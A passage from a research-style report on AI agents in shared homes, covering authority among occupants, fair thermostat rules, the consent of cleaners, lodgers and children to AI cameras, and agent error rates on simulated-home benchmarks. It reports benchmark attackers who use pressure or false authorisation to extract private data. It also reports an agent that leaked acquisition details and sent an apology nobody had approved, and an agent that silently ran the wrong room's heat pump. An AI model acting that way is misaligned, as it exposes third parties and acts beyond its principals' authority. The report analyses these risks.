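Nearly every model lost accuracy when instructions conflicted. Some of the loss may have come from the conflict cases being harder tasks, since removing everyone but the highest-ranked person from them didn't help every model. GPT-4o-mini improved by 6 points and Qwen3-30B by 11, but GPT-5.2 stayed level and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost 7 points when the prompt gave a junior employee the top authority, apparently because it still gave some weight to job titles. A home agent might make a similar mistake by treating a parent as outranking an adult child who owns the house.

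The privacy and usefulness scores have to be read together. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked private information, but it also failed to help many people who were entitled to an answer. In a home, an agent like that would never tell Chloe when Ben is in, but it also wouldn't tell Ben whether he left his own window open. GLM-5.3 did well on both scores, so a model can protect privacy and still be useful.

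Privacy scores also fell as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 97 to 82 within five rounds. Many of these conversations included someone applying pressure, claiming false authorisation or playing a role, so ordinary family talk may cause a smaller decline. However, a home agent talks to the same people for months, which could make the decline larger. The presence of other users affected models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost three times as much privacy with colleagues in the conversation as it did alone with the attacker, while GPT-5.2 protected private information when others were present but leaked it in about a third of cases when alone with the attacker.

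The meeting task was the hardest. GLM-5.3, the best performer, arranged a valid meeting 80% of the time, and other models often settled on a meeting before hearing from everyone. When one organiser spoke for all the participants and the calendars stayed the same, success rose by 15 to 32 points in the four models tested this way. The main difficulty was keeping track of several people, which an agent must also do when it asks Ana, Ben and Chloe about the heating.

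Yang and colleagues call their fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They say that authority in real use should come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and that people should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. The benchmark scores therefore measure how well a model obeys an existing written ranking. Most homes, unlike offices with an organisation chart, have no such ranking, and newer models that obey rankings better would not provide one.

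### Settling conflicts in code

Ordinary software outside the model can also apply the ranking. *Who's Controlling My Device?* (Sikder, Babun and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, Kratos+, which contains no language model. Each person states acceptable settings for a device, such as a temperature range, and belongs to a numbered priority class. The owner is in class 0, and higher numbers mean lower priority. People can add newcomers only to their own class or to one with lower priority.

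When one person ranks higher than another and their thermostat ranges don't overlap, Kratos+ applies the higher-ranked person's range and notifies both people. If the ranges overlap, it still applies the higher-ranked person's range, but asks that person whether the overlapping part would be acceptable.

When users of equal rank request overlapping ranges, Kratos+ uses the overlap. If Alice wants 60–70 °F and Bob wants 65–75, the thermostat is set to 65–70. When the ranges don't overlap, Kratos+ proposes an average range and applies it if both users agree. Otherwise, a higher-ranked user or the administrator decides. For devices that are only on or off, users of equal rank decide by majority vote.

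Suppose Ana and Ben are both in class 0 in Ana's house, and Ana would accept 21–23 °C and Ben 18–20 °C. Kratos+ would propose 19.5–21.5 °C. If Ben refused, the decision would go to the administrator, who is Ana, so a procedure that otherwise looks neutral would let one party settle the dispute. Chloe, a lodger in a lower class, could at most get the part of her range that overlaps with theirs, and only if they accepted it.

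Kratos+ enforces the result inside the control apps or at the home's router. The router can block a guest's commands to the lock after midnight, but the app has to enforce temperature limits, because encryption prevents the router from distinguishing a request for 20 degrees from one for 26.

The researchers had 43 smart-home users, in 14 groups, take household roles and write policies for a test home with 17 devices. Kratos+ resolved all 247 sets of policies, taking 0.2 to 1.2 seconds on average depending on the scenario. Its designers also defined what counted as resolved, so this result shows that the software worked as they specified. Users rated it 4.6 out of 5, but they were playing roles and did not have to live with the negotiated settings.

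In their earlier survey of 72 people aged 16 to 44, 64 had found that someone else in the household had changed their settings, and had to revisit them. When asked what should happen if a lower-ranked person's wish conflicts with a higher-ranked person's, 33 would reject the lower-ranked person's wish and 25 would ask the higher-ranked person to reconsider. Cleaners, babysitters and guests ranked lowest, and most of the questions took the point of view of the people doing the ranking.

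### What households did with the controls

Zeng and Roesner's app could limit device use by role or location, let a child use a device only with an adult nearby, and send permission requests to someone with more authority. Most of the seven households that used it tried the restrictions in the first days and then settled on the least restrictive setting.

The occupants trusted each other and also found the restrictions inconvenient, because forgetting to turn off a light was a more common problem than misuse of the remote control. However, one woman gave her husband a child's permissions because he had caused confusion by pairing the same devices several times.

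Only a group of three housemates kept any restriction on. Each had a smart bulb in her bedroom that only she could control. Nobody ever tried to switch on another's light, yet one of them called the setting "comforting". Their arrangement is the closest in the study to Chloe's, and it suggests that housemates want limits on who can control their devices even when nobody tries to override them.

Zeng and Roesner recruited through Facebook advertisements aimed at smart-home enthusiasts, and most of the devices were lights. Their results can't show what happens when people disagree about money, heat or cameras. The households also used the app before language models could act on overheard remarks.

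Participants in Chandra and Navneet's study had more complaints, perhaps because the researchers sought out children, older adults and neurodivergent people, who often get less say over household technology. One man said his assistant "always answers my wife first". An older participant didn't know why the assistant had helped a grandson with a game before dealing with a medication reminder. The children in a 12-person workshop asked for fair turn-taking, and an adult suggested a log showing whom the assistant had helped first.

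Chandra and Navneet responded with their own small language model, which answers the whole household as one agent. In one trial, four family members typed conflicting requests at midnight. A child wanted to play, one adult wanted to celebrate, another wanted quiet, and an older relative wanted everything switched off. The single model gave each person a considered reply, while separate models for each person produced several irrelevant answers. The 36 testers rated the app 4.2 out of 5.

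The figures behind the comparison are hard to rely on. The paper's abstract puts fairness at 90% for the single agent and 85% for the separate models, but the introduction gives 82% and 61%. Another language model did much of the scoring, and when it returned nothing usable, the software substituted scores with a generous minimum. The complaints are better evidence than the scores, and they show that people notice the order in which a machine serves them and want a reason for it.

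### Three ways to set one thermostat

For temperature, the household can use numbers to set how much each person's wish counts. The agent could ask everyone at home for a preferred setting and pass the answers to a few lines of code. For example, Ana might say 22, Ben 19 and Chloe 20.

If the administrator decides, the thermostat is set to 22 degrees, which is 3 degrees too warm for Ben and 2 too warm for Chloe. The mean of the three preferences is 20.3 degrees, and the median, or middle value, is 20.

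Suppose Ben realizes he can shift the mean by exaggerating, and asks for 15. The total drops from 61 to 57 and the mean falls to 19, the temperature he wanted. Ana can respond by asking for 26, which brings the mean back to 20.3. After a few evenings, the agent can't rely on anyone's stated preference, and Chloe, who has been honest throughout, has lost her influence.

If the agent uses the median request, occupants gain nothing by exaggerating. If Ben asks for 15, the three requests are 15, 20 and 22, and the median is still 20. He could change it only by asking for more than 20, which would make the room warmer than he wants. Ana, who wants it warmer, could only make it colder. Duncan Black, in 1948, and Hervé Moulin, in 1980, worked out the general result. If each person has one best setting and likes others less the further they are from it, nobody can gain by misreporting under the median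 rule.

| Rule | Honest answers | Ben says 15 | Ben says 15, but answers below 18 count as 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator decides | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Mean | 20.3 | 19 | 20 |
| Median | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The last column adds the health floor of 18 degrees from the list of rules for Ana's house. If the code applies the floor only to the final result, it changes nothing here, because 19 is already above 18. If the code applies it to each answer before the calculation, it also limits how far Ben can pull down the mean.

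The floor on the final result protects people whom the rule would otherwise leave cold. If Ben and Chloe both wanted 16 while Ana was ill and wanted 22, the median would be 16, and the floor would raise it to 18. The administrator rule needs a floor even more, because one person can lower the temperature alone. Code should enforce the floor, because a model may suggest temperatures outside a sensible range. *Negotiating Comfort* (2025) simulated a family choosing a heater setting, with language-model agents playing the family members. Early runs without a reference table could produce suggestions such as 1 or 100 degrees.

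When Chloe is out, Ana's 22 and Ben's 19 have no middle value, and averaging them brings back the incentive to exaggerate. Moulin's solution was to add fixed votes that belong to nobody. If the household agrees in advance on a standing vote of 20, the median of 19, 20 and 22 is 20 again, and neither Ana nor Ben can get a better result by lying. The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Ben's vote of 15 counts the same whether he has a fever or is in a bad mood, so the household still needs a way to make exceptions.

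Yang and colleagues' formula can produce all these rules. If everybody has the same weight and the designer defines discomfort as the square of the gap between the room's temperature and the preferred one, total discomfort is lowest at the mean preference. If the designer uses the gap itself, it is lowest at the median. Giving Ana all the weight produces the administrator rule. So a designer who wants to "maximise everyone's comfort equally" still has to choose, by defining comfort, between 20 and 20.3, and between a rule that lets people gain by exaggerating and one that doesn't.

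Nobody seems to have built a working assistant that applies such rules. Chen and colleagues found that researchers had proposed borrowing from voting theory, but they found no demonstrated system that reliably turned several people's wishes into a plan that was both workable and fair.

### Who should have the say

There are good reasons for the administrator rule, despite its result of 22. Ana pays for the gas and has to deal with a frozen pipe, everyone knows whom to ask, and the platforms already work this way. But the administrator is often just the person who enjoyed setting up the devices, who may be neither the owner nor the one who feels the cold. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of families' energy use, describes how one person's preferred temperature or schedule, once in the system, can come to look like a household decision and last like one. The power to set it also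 followed gender lines. The study recommends keeping such settings visible and open to challenge, including by children, and treats arguing and overriding as part of how a family revises what it values.

Equal say answers that complaint and suits housemates who split the bills, but it suits Ana's house less well. Ben could vote for 25 degrees at Ana's expense, and the couple could outvote Chloe whenever they agree. That may be tolerable for the temperature of a shared room. But on a yes-or-no question such as whether the hallway camera records, the couple would outvote her every time, even though the footage would show when she comes and goes. Whether to record her should depend on her consent rather than on a vote.

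The three housemates chose to divide authority by room. Chloe would control her own radiator and lights, subject to limits that protect the building, and the agent would refuse requests from anyone else, including Ana, to change them. This settles a large share of possible conflicts without the agent having to weigh one occupant's wishes against another's. However, it requires a separate valve on each radiator and doesn't settle who controls the kitchen, the hallway and the front door.

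Another approach gives weight to the people an action affects. Under such a rule, Dev could turn up the heating while he works alone in the house on a Tuesday morning, even though he has no account. Kratos+ has a simple version in which a child's temperature range applies when the child is home alone, and a parent's applies once the parent returns. This is attractive because whoever is in the room feels the discomfort. But the system has to know who is there, so a fairer thermostat needs more sensing. The rule can also leave people worse off for going out, for example if Ana comes home to a cold house every evening.

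For Ana's house, these ideas work better in layers than as alternatives. Fixed limits come first and apply to everyone, including Ana. Each person then controls their own room. In shared rooms, the code uses the median temperature requested by the people at home, with a standing vote of 20 degrees to break ties, and anyone can ask for an exception that expires after a few hours. Ana still makes the decisions that affect her money or liability, such as the monthly heating budget. The agent only collects the numbers, explains the result and passes on objections. Two people who never argue about the heating don't need these rules and could let whoever gets up first set the thermostat.

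### What model guidelines say about everyone else

Where no household rule exists, the model relies on its developer's training. Anthropic recognises three kinds of principal for Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, also allows for several users. An operator can tell Claude how to rank them and can give different users authority over different matters, much as an organisation does. This could cover a rule such as "Chloe decides about her room", provided an operator writes it down.

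Claude should treat instructions from people who are not its principals as information that it need not follow, but it should still care about their wellbeing and be honest and considerate towards them. The constitution's example is the other side in a negotiation, whom Claude should treat decently without representing. If Ana types "Chloe says she's cold, ignore her", Claude should still consider that Chloe is cold. It might mention this, or object if the room was dangerously cold, but it would not normally turn up the heating against Ana's wishes.

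OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command", a set order the model follows when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. When the model fills in details of a task itself, it should keep real-world side effects under control. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, followed by harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want, but Chloe gives no instructions that count, so her protection has to come from the values of harm minimisation and care.

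Both companies' guidelines would probably stop a model from making the lodger's room freezing cold on request, but neither has a rule for two users of equal standing who want the thermostat at 22°C and 19°C. The guidelines also depend on the model knowing who is in the home. The snapshot that Home Assistant sends lists rooms and devices, and a model can't tell from the name "Guest room" that somebody has lived there for two years. If Chloe speaks to a speaker linked to Ana's account and the software attaches no name, the model receives her words as Ana's and mistakenly treats her as a principal. Anthropic adds that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

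A household can partly resolve disagreements between occupants by adding a few lines to the agent's instructions, naming each occupant and their rooms and asking the agent to check with that person before changing anything there. Only someone with access to the settings can write those lines.

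## Consent of occupants who did not set up the system

When Ana approves an outside agent's connection to her Google Home, her approval doesn't show whether Ben, Chloe or Dev want the agent. They never see the approval page, yet the agent will be able to search recordings of all three. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the general problem of whose consent should count when an agent's actions affect people who have never used it.

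A person consents to something when they know what it involves, can refuse without suffering for it, and can change their mind later, so a lack of complaint is not enough. A weekly cleaner, for example, meets none of these conditions by default. The cleaner may not know that the hallway camera uses AI, has no account through which to refuse, and may lose the job by objecting.

### Four things to agree to

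The hallway camera films Dev, the lock records when his code opened the door, and the speaker may record part of a phone call if it activates by mistake. Software may then turn the footage into text ("a man vacuums the hallway") and perhaps attach his name. Ana can see the result, and as administrator she also decides whether Ben may look up what Dev did. The agent can also affect Dev without recording him, by lowering the heating, playing a message or locking the door while he is upstairs.

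Dev might accept the camera, which could protect him if something goes missing, but object to a written log of his breaks. Chloe might not mind the lock recording when she comes home but object to Ben reading the record. People who accept that a company stores their data may still care whether a housemate can see it. Chen and colleagues reviewed research on shared AI accounts in which users left out sensitive details, deleted their histories or moved to private accounts because they expected the other users to look.

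Changes to the surroundings need a less strict rule than the other three. People don't ask a cleaner's consent before turning on a lamp, and Dev can't veto Ana's heating. In most cases, a warning and a manual override are enough. But Dev should be able to refuse a lock that turns while he is inside, or a speaker that gives him instructions.

### What AI adds to a hallway camera

An ordinary camera films Dev for three hours. To find out how long he rested, Ana would have to skim all the footage, so most weeks she wouldn't bother. Dev had some protection because checking was tedious, but in 2026 Google removed most of that tedium.

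On 28 April Google began adding AI descriptions to the camera timeline for subscribers to its more expensive plan, so Ana can read Tuesday morning as a list of events. On 11 May it let the voice assistant use facts that customers had saved about other people. Google's example is "our nanny's name is Alice", which lets the assistant look for a face labelled Alice when a parent asks whether the nanny has arrived. The customer chooses to save the name, and Google doesn't describe any step where Alice agrees. Since 2 June, subscribers in every supported country have been able to ask a speaker "What happened while I was at work today?" and hear a summary, which was previously possible only in the United States.

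The camera-triggered routines that followed on 27 May go beyond reporting. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* quotes Google's promise that "anything your camera can see" can become a trigger. One of Google's suggestions is "Person takes out the trash". If Ana wrote a rule that alerted her whenever somebody carried a bag out of the front door, Dev would set it off by doing his job and would have no way of knowing the rule existed.

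The outside agents that Google began allowing in September can use all this. Constantin writes that they can report how long the lights stayed on and build their own dashboards. An agent could therefore chart Dev's hours from the door log, the lights and the clips without Ana ever opening the camera app. Google has also offered event history and plain-language camera search to developers of other apps. Customers can choose to send clips to Google, partly for training AI models, including clips that show other people.

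Descriptions also involve judgement, and Dev kneeling to clean a skirting board may become "a man sits on the floor". For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK (the lead author is not the He of the 2018 permissions survey). Some live-in workers whose employers' cameras detected a baby's crying worried that their response time would become a measure of their performance. One said the camera seemed to be "watching what kind of person I am, not just what I do".

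Face recognition is the hardest of these functions to refuse. The software has to measure a face to check whether it matches a saved one, so if recognition is on, the camera measures Dev's face every Tuesday even though he has said no. Google treats recognition as a camera setting, which applies to everyone in front of the lens. AI Central reported that outside agents need separate approval to access face data, but Ana gives that approval, so it doesn't help Dev. The only way to respect his refusal fully is to switch recognition off while he is there.

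### Norms of the setting

Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, explains what could go wrong with sharing Dev's arrival time better than calling it "private" does, because Ana is entitled to know that he came on Tuesday. The theory holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Each flow has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the condition on which it passes.

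Suppose the lock notifies Ana that her cleaner, Dev, arrived at 10:25, so that she can pay him for the right hours. That fits the norms between a cleaner and a client. Dev has reason to object if her agent passes his arrival time to his agency, because the recipient has changed. He also has reason to object if the agent keeps the record for two years and produces it in an argument about pay, because the conditions of use have changed. Both objections hold even though Ana already knew when he arrived.

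Agents can easily make this kind of mistake, because one agent may read the email, the calendar and the home's log together. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how a startup's agent in 2025 disclosed confidential information about a possible acquisition to an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. Ana's agent could similarly disclose information from the door log if Dev's agency emailed to ask how he was getting on.

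The theory relies on norms, so its weakness is that it seems to justify filming cleaners once most employers do it. Its defenders reply that a new flow of information must also serve the purposes of the setting. People hire cleaners to get a clean house, and a record of every break does little to help with that, though Ana might answer that the record matters because she pays by the hour.

In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018), Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues used the theory to study which information flows people accept. They combined eight devices with different recipients, kinds of data and conditions to produce 3,840 flows, such as a fitness tracker sending its owner's exercise routine to the owner's doctor with the owner's consent. They had 1,731 American adults each rate 82 flows on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable)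 to 2 (completely acceptable). The table gives each condition's lowest and highest average rating across the recipients, who ranged from the owner's family to the police.

| Condition | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has consented | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| In an emergency | −0.33 | 0.86 |
| The owner is notified | −0.82 | 0.40 |
| The data is stored indefinitely | −1.53 | −0.87 |
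| The data is used for advertising | −1.51 | −1.24 |

Consent was the only condition that earned a positive average score with every recipient. Notifying people was not enough for some recipients. Data flows that a privacy policy allowed scored higher than unconditional ones but still below zero with nearly every recipient, so accepting an app's terms, as Ana did, made little difference. The recipient and the condition also affected scores much more than the device and the type of data. People therefore probably care more about who may search the hallway footage than about which of two cameras is used.

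A major limit of the survey for shared homes is that every question was about the device owner's data, so the person who consented was always the person the data described. In Ana's house those are different people. Apthorpe and colleagues left children, spouses, roommates and guests to later studies. Their participants were also younger and better educated than Americans in general, and they answered years before anyone could ask a camera questions in plain language.

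### When one person's permission exposes another

Ana may read her own email, calendar and door log. If she lets an agent read all three, she also exposes whatever they contain about Dev, which is a second-hand privacy harm. Suppose Dev has emailed that his back is bad again, the calendar shows he moved two Tuesdays for hospital appointments, and the camera's descriptions record him sitting down more often. He could reasonably expect Ana to know the first two facts, but an agent that she asks "Should we keep Dev on?" could combine all three into a guess about his health.

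Chen and colleagues found that assistants involve people who don't use them in two ways, through the user's files and through nearby sensors. Researchers had built or tested responses to only 32 of the 118 risks in the review, which covers risks to users as well as non-users. They had only proposed responses to another 70, and offered none for the remaining 16. Only six of the risks came from households, so evidence of harm in homes is also limited.

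The tested protections for bystanders mostly limit what the assistant captures. One system for headset cameras crops each image before uploading it, and some audio filters drop voices other than the owner's. These protections help, but in the cropping system the user confirms the upload and the people in the picture have no say.

Withdrawing consent is harder once data has been shared. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that a second agent may keep acting as if consent still held, and that recipients may already have stored the data. If Dev changes his mind in June, Ana can stop the camera at once, but an outside agent may still have summaries of his work in May.

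### Saying no to an employer

Workers in the UK study often knew about the cameras but could not refuse them. Several migrant workers, whose agencies controlled their placements, feared losing their job, their visa or any future placement. He and colleagues call their consent "largely nominal". Contracts mentioned "CCTV" but not the cameras' sound detection or how long the employer would keep the footage. One nanny, who had cameras in her bedroom, had seen an employer slap a colleague after watching the colleague use her phone on camera. When the employer demanded the nanny's phone, she handed it over.

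Some workers got changes by asking, including one who persuaded an employer to move a camera from a bedroom to the living room, but employers refused others on security grounds. Many also saw benefits in cameras, since footage can settle disputes between a nanny and a child, and a few felt safer with cameras when the rules were clear. The study relies on the accounts of 18 people and did not include interviews with employers or inspections of the devices, so it can show how consent fails but can't measure how often that happens.

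*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) examines what changed in Jordan after a 2023 data protection law gave people formal data rights. It compares 30 interviews from 2022 with 28 from 2025, which included 16 people from the first round. The law does not make clear how it applies inside private homes. It made people more aware of privacy, but households that had justified their cameras as a security measure now justified them as legal. The researchers call this the compliance paradox. Under Jordan's sponsorship system, a migrant domestic worker cannot resign, change employers or leave the country without the employer's written approval.

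This is a serious problem for any design that relies mainly on consent. In one of those homes, the worker would sign a consent screen, and the employer would have one more document to cite. Dev is in a much better position, but he is still under some pressure, and a procedure for asking him has to allow for it.

### A procedure for Dev's Tuesdays

Ana needs to tell Dev about the system before he accepts the job and again when he first arrives. She should name each device and its room, and explain what the AI does with the data, who sees it and how long they keep it, in a language he reads easily. He et al. add that the home should signal when AI is analysing people, through a sound or display that needs no app and that an employer can't tamper with.

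Companies have reasons to make recording notices discreet. *From Rights to Rites* (Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 33 people who work on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One explained that the team softened the tone of compulsory recording announcements because "ethics should still feel polite". The aim was to avoid interrupting conversations, which a family may appreciate, but a notice does not help occupants who did not set up the system if they miss it.

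He then gets a separate choice for each function. Silence counts as a no.

| Function | What Dev would be agreeing to | If he refuses or doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway recording | Filming in one place, kept for a stated time | Camera off on Tuesdays from ten to one |
| Descriptions and daily summaries | Text about what he did | Off during those hours |
| Face recognition | A saved face with his name | Off during those hours, and no saved face |
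| Camera-triggered routines | Rules that his movements can set off | Paused during those hours |
| Access for Ben, Chloe or an outside agent | Named people and agents seeing his records | Only Ana sees when he used his door code |
| Speaker messages and automatic locking | Changes around him while he works | Ana texts him, and he locks the door himself |

Ana can do most of what is in the last column with a fixed schedule. If something goes missing while the camera is off, she and Dev both lose evidence, and Dev might want the recording for that reason.

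Occupants may be unable to refuse some functions. If Ana insists on a doorbell camera outside, she should tell Dev before he takes the job and call it a condition, because calling it consent would suggest that he had a choice.

Nobody should ask occupants to accept a camera in a private room such as a bathroom or bedroom. A worker in the UK study also wanted a break area that employers could not monitor without consent. In Ana's house, this could be the kitchen.

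For Dev, the cleaner, refusing the camera without penalty means keeping the same hours and pay, and not having the agent ask again every week. The system can make the refusal easy for Ana, Dev's employer, by switching the camera off automatically so that she has nothing to rearrange, but it can't stop her from quietly finding another cleaner a month later.

Dev should be able to withdraw by sending a text. Collection should then stop, and Ana should delete his saved face, the descriptions and any clips, including the copies that outside agents hold. The same should happen automatically when he leaves the job. Workers in the UK study had found a predecessor's voice history still stored in an employer's speaker, and one asked, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?" Ana could keep a clip relevant to an ongoing dispute, provided Dev knows she has it.

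Occupants should be asked again when a system gains new abilities. If Dev agreed in March 2026 to a camera that records, by the end of the year the same camera could describe him in writing, start routines when he walked past and supply clips to outside agents, none of which he had agreed to. Asking him about every update would soon wear him down, and people who face constant requests tend to say yes without reading. It is better to leave each new function off for anyone who hasn't agreed to it, and to ask only when Ana wants to use it. Vishwarupe and colleagues heard of a similar practice inside the companies, called staged consent, and of limits on what a product learns in sensitive areas. However, the platforms' controls mostly apply to cameras and accounts rather than to individual occupants, so Ana would have to apply this rule for Dev herself.

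### A child, a guest, a lodger and a person with dementia

Suppose Ben's nine-year-old daughter stays at weekends. Google lets only a parent invite a child's account, switches off its access to the home's history and settings, and bars it from managing the library of saved faces. She therefore can't remove her own face, and a parent has to decide for her, which is reasonable at nine but less so at fifteen. The procedure should explain the system to her now and give her more say as she gets older. If she objects to being monitored, Ben might keep the alert that she has reached the door but stop the written account of her afternoons, unless he fears a specific danger. His permission doesn't cover the friends she brings home, whose parents don't know about the cameras, so face recognition should stay off while they visit.

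The full six-question procedure is too much for a dinner guest, so the household has to rely on defaults. The system turns off the indoor camera and does not save the guest's name, and Ana mentions the doorbell camera. If the guest stays overnight, she also unplugs the speaker in the spare room.

Consent is hardest to establish for Chloe, the lodger, because she can't avoid the hallway and Ana can ask her to leave. Ana can't infer much about what Chloe would accept freely from a yes she gave while looking for a room. Ana could let Chloe see the home's history too, but then Chloe could also read about Ben and Dev, who didn't agree to that. It is better to remove the need for consent. A camera outside the front door, or a sensor that reports only whether the door is open, would cover most of Ana's worry about burglars without recording when Chloe goes to her room. If Ana still wants an indoor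 camera, she can set it to run only when everybody is out.

Suppose Ana's father, who has dementia, moves in. He may agree to a camera in the morning and be frightened by it at night, so Ana can't rely on one answer for long. She should ask about one function at a time, in plain words, when he is most alert, and consider anything he said about such devices before he became ill. The companies' staff told Vishwarupe and colleagues that they read silence or hesitation as a sign of discomfort. Her father's silence might mean discomfort, confusion or nothing at all, but clear distress should count as a refusal.

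When an occupant can't decide whether to accept a camera, someone has to decide for them. The caregiver who holds the account has a conflict of interest because the camera saves her work, so someone who knows the occupant and doesn't hold the account should review the choice. The reviewer should start with the least intrusive device, such as a door sensor that alerts the caregiver if the occupant goes out at night. Changes to the surroundings may be worse for the occupant than recording, since a voice from an empty room or lights that change on their own can be alarming.

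### What to prohibit outright

Consent to a camera means something when it comes from a worker who has a dozen other clients and would lose little by refusing, but almost nothing when it comes from a live-in carer whose home and visa depend on the employer. When the person asking for consent also controls the other's wages, housing or right to stay in the country, a better form or a clearer notice doesn't help much. It is better to forbid the most harmful uses, even if the occupant has signed a consent form.

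The clearest candidate for a ban is a camera or microphone in a room where somebody else sleeps, washes or undresses. He et al. recommend banning surveillance of domestic workers in bedrooms and bathrooms. A total ban would go too far, because a person with epilepsy may want a camera by the bed in case of a seizure. The rule could allow a device that the person in the room chose and controls. However, one partner could pressure the other into choosing a device, and a procedure that relies on asking for consent can't prevent covert monitoring of a partner.

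Enforcement is weak. A platform could refuse to film in a room labelled "bedroom", but the person who set up the system could label another occupant's bedroom "office". Software can catch careless violations, but dealing with deliberate ones takes contracts, agencies that stand up for workers, and data-protection or housing law.

A ban on judging domestic workers by AI descriptions of their behaviour is debatable. Employers have a legitimate interest in whether the work gets done, and footage has sometimes helped workers answer unfair accusations. Under such a ban, people could still watch a clip when there is a specific complaint. But a running score based on crying alerts, movement and pauses can make care look like idleness, and a worker who can't see the score can't correct it. Employers also don't need a score to check whether the house has been cleaned, because they can look at the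 floors.

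## Wrong actions through error and through planted instructions

An agent that can't open the front door can still misread a request, pick the wrong room or write a rule that runs at the wrong hour. It may also obey instructions that a stranger has planted in text it reads. Researchers have measured ordinary mistakes mostly in simulated homes, and obedience to planted instructions mostly in office tasks such as email and banking, so neither set of figures describes a real house exactly.

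### How a smart-home test works

Most tests simulate the house with a computer program that tracks the rooms, the devices and their current states, and gives the agent tools like those of a real platform. After the agent acts on a request, the program compares the devices' states with the requested ones. "Set the living room to 20 degrees" succeeds if the living-room thermostat ends up at 20, whatever steps the agent took. *SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and four universities, also fails an agent that changes a device the request didn't concern. When the right response is an answer or a refusal, there is no device state to compare, so another language model usually grades the reply.

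*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home and adds a clock that can run fast. If the agent schedules a light to go off when the dishwasher finishes, the simulator jumps ahead to that point and checks the light. The simulated devices follow the Matter standard, so an agent has to switch on an air conditioner before it can change the fan speed.

In these test homes, unlike real ones, nobody walks in and changes a setting halfway through a task. The tests also contain far more awkward requests than a normal day would. The scores are therefore a good guide to what goes wrong, but a poor guide to how often it would go wrong in Ana's house.

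### Where agents fail

SMH-Bench tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks, in homes ranging from small flats to one with 135 devices. The table shows the percentage of tasks the three best models completed when they had to look up device states themselves, as an agent on a real platform does.

| Type of request | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clear command | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
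| Several devices or conditions | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.0 |
| Vague request | 92.0 | 91.3 | 84.7 |
| Rule for later | 64.0 | 68.7 | 49.3 |
| Follow-up in a conversation | 88.5 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| Remembered preference | 86.0 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Question about the home | 88.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| All tasks | 85.2 | 84.1 | 79.6 |

SimuHome, which tested 18 models, also found them weak at scheduling actions for later. The best of them, GPT-5.1, completed 60% of requests like "in ten minutes", 72% of those like "when the dishwasher finishes", and 56% of those that needed two machines to finish together. These models are now old and their makers have released stronger ones, so a new run would probably produce higher scores.

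Scheduling is difficult partly because the agent isn't told whether a scheduled command worked. If it sends a bad command directly, the simulator returns an error and the agent can try again. Over 40% of the direct-control tasks it completed succeeded this way. When it schedules a command, it receives only a confirmation that the schedule exists. If the command then fails at 7 pm, the agent isn't told, and real platforms work in much the same way. When Seo and colleagues told an agent to review its own schedules, it repaired at most 18.5% of its failures on one type of request and none on another. When the system told it that the commands had failed, it repaired between 55% and 67%. Platforms could therefore catch many of these errors by reporting failed rules back to the agent, though this wouldn't catch a rule that runs without error at the wrong hour.

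People also ask for things the house can't do. In one SimuHome task, the user asked to warm the kitchen with its heat pump, but the kitchen didn't have one. GPT-4.1 ran the heat pump in the living room instead of pointing this out. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 170,000 instructions, many of them impossible, for 100 simulated homes. When every part of a request covering several devices was impossible, GPT-4o never got the whole request right. With a few worked examples in its prompt, it got 62% of these requests right.

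Requests that mixed possible and impossible parts were harder still. The best model, o3-mini, got 38.5% of them completely right, even with examples. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its operations that were correct with the share of required operations it performed, was much higher, at 85.6%. The scores differ because a mixed request contained about six operations on average, and an agent that gets each operation right 86% of the time gets all six right only about 40% of the time.

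Those models are old too. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones on a sample of the same mixed requests. The best F1 score was 89.9%, from a Grok 4 model with an automatically tuned prompt. By the same rough calculation, the agent would still make a mistake on about half of such requests. "Shut the house down for the night" is a request of this size, and a person who hears the lights click off may not check whether the heating went off too.

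Vague requests have become easier for agents that can inspect devices before acting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61.3% of them when it had to answer at once from a summary of the home, and 91.3% when it could inspect devices first. But people also point at things or say "that humming noise". *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) paired spoken requests with pictures and sound from the room. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 73.4% of the requests, compared with 82.3% for people. The gap came from requests that depended on the surroundings; when the speaker named the device, the model did almost as well as people (81.0% compared with 82.1%).

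Agents can also make mistakes when using stored preferences. In *Trust Your Memory*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 389 test cases from the logs of real smart-home customers. Some cases required the agent to apply a stored preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored highest, at 79%, but it still erred in about a quarter of the cases where stored preferences were irrelevant to the request.

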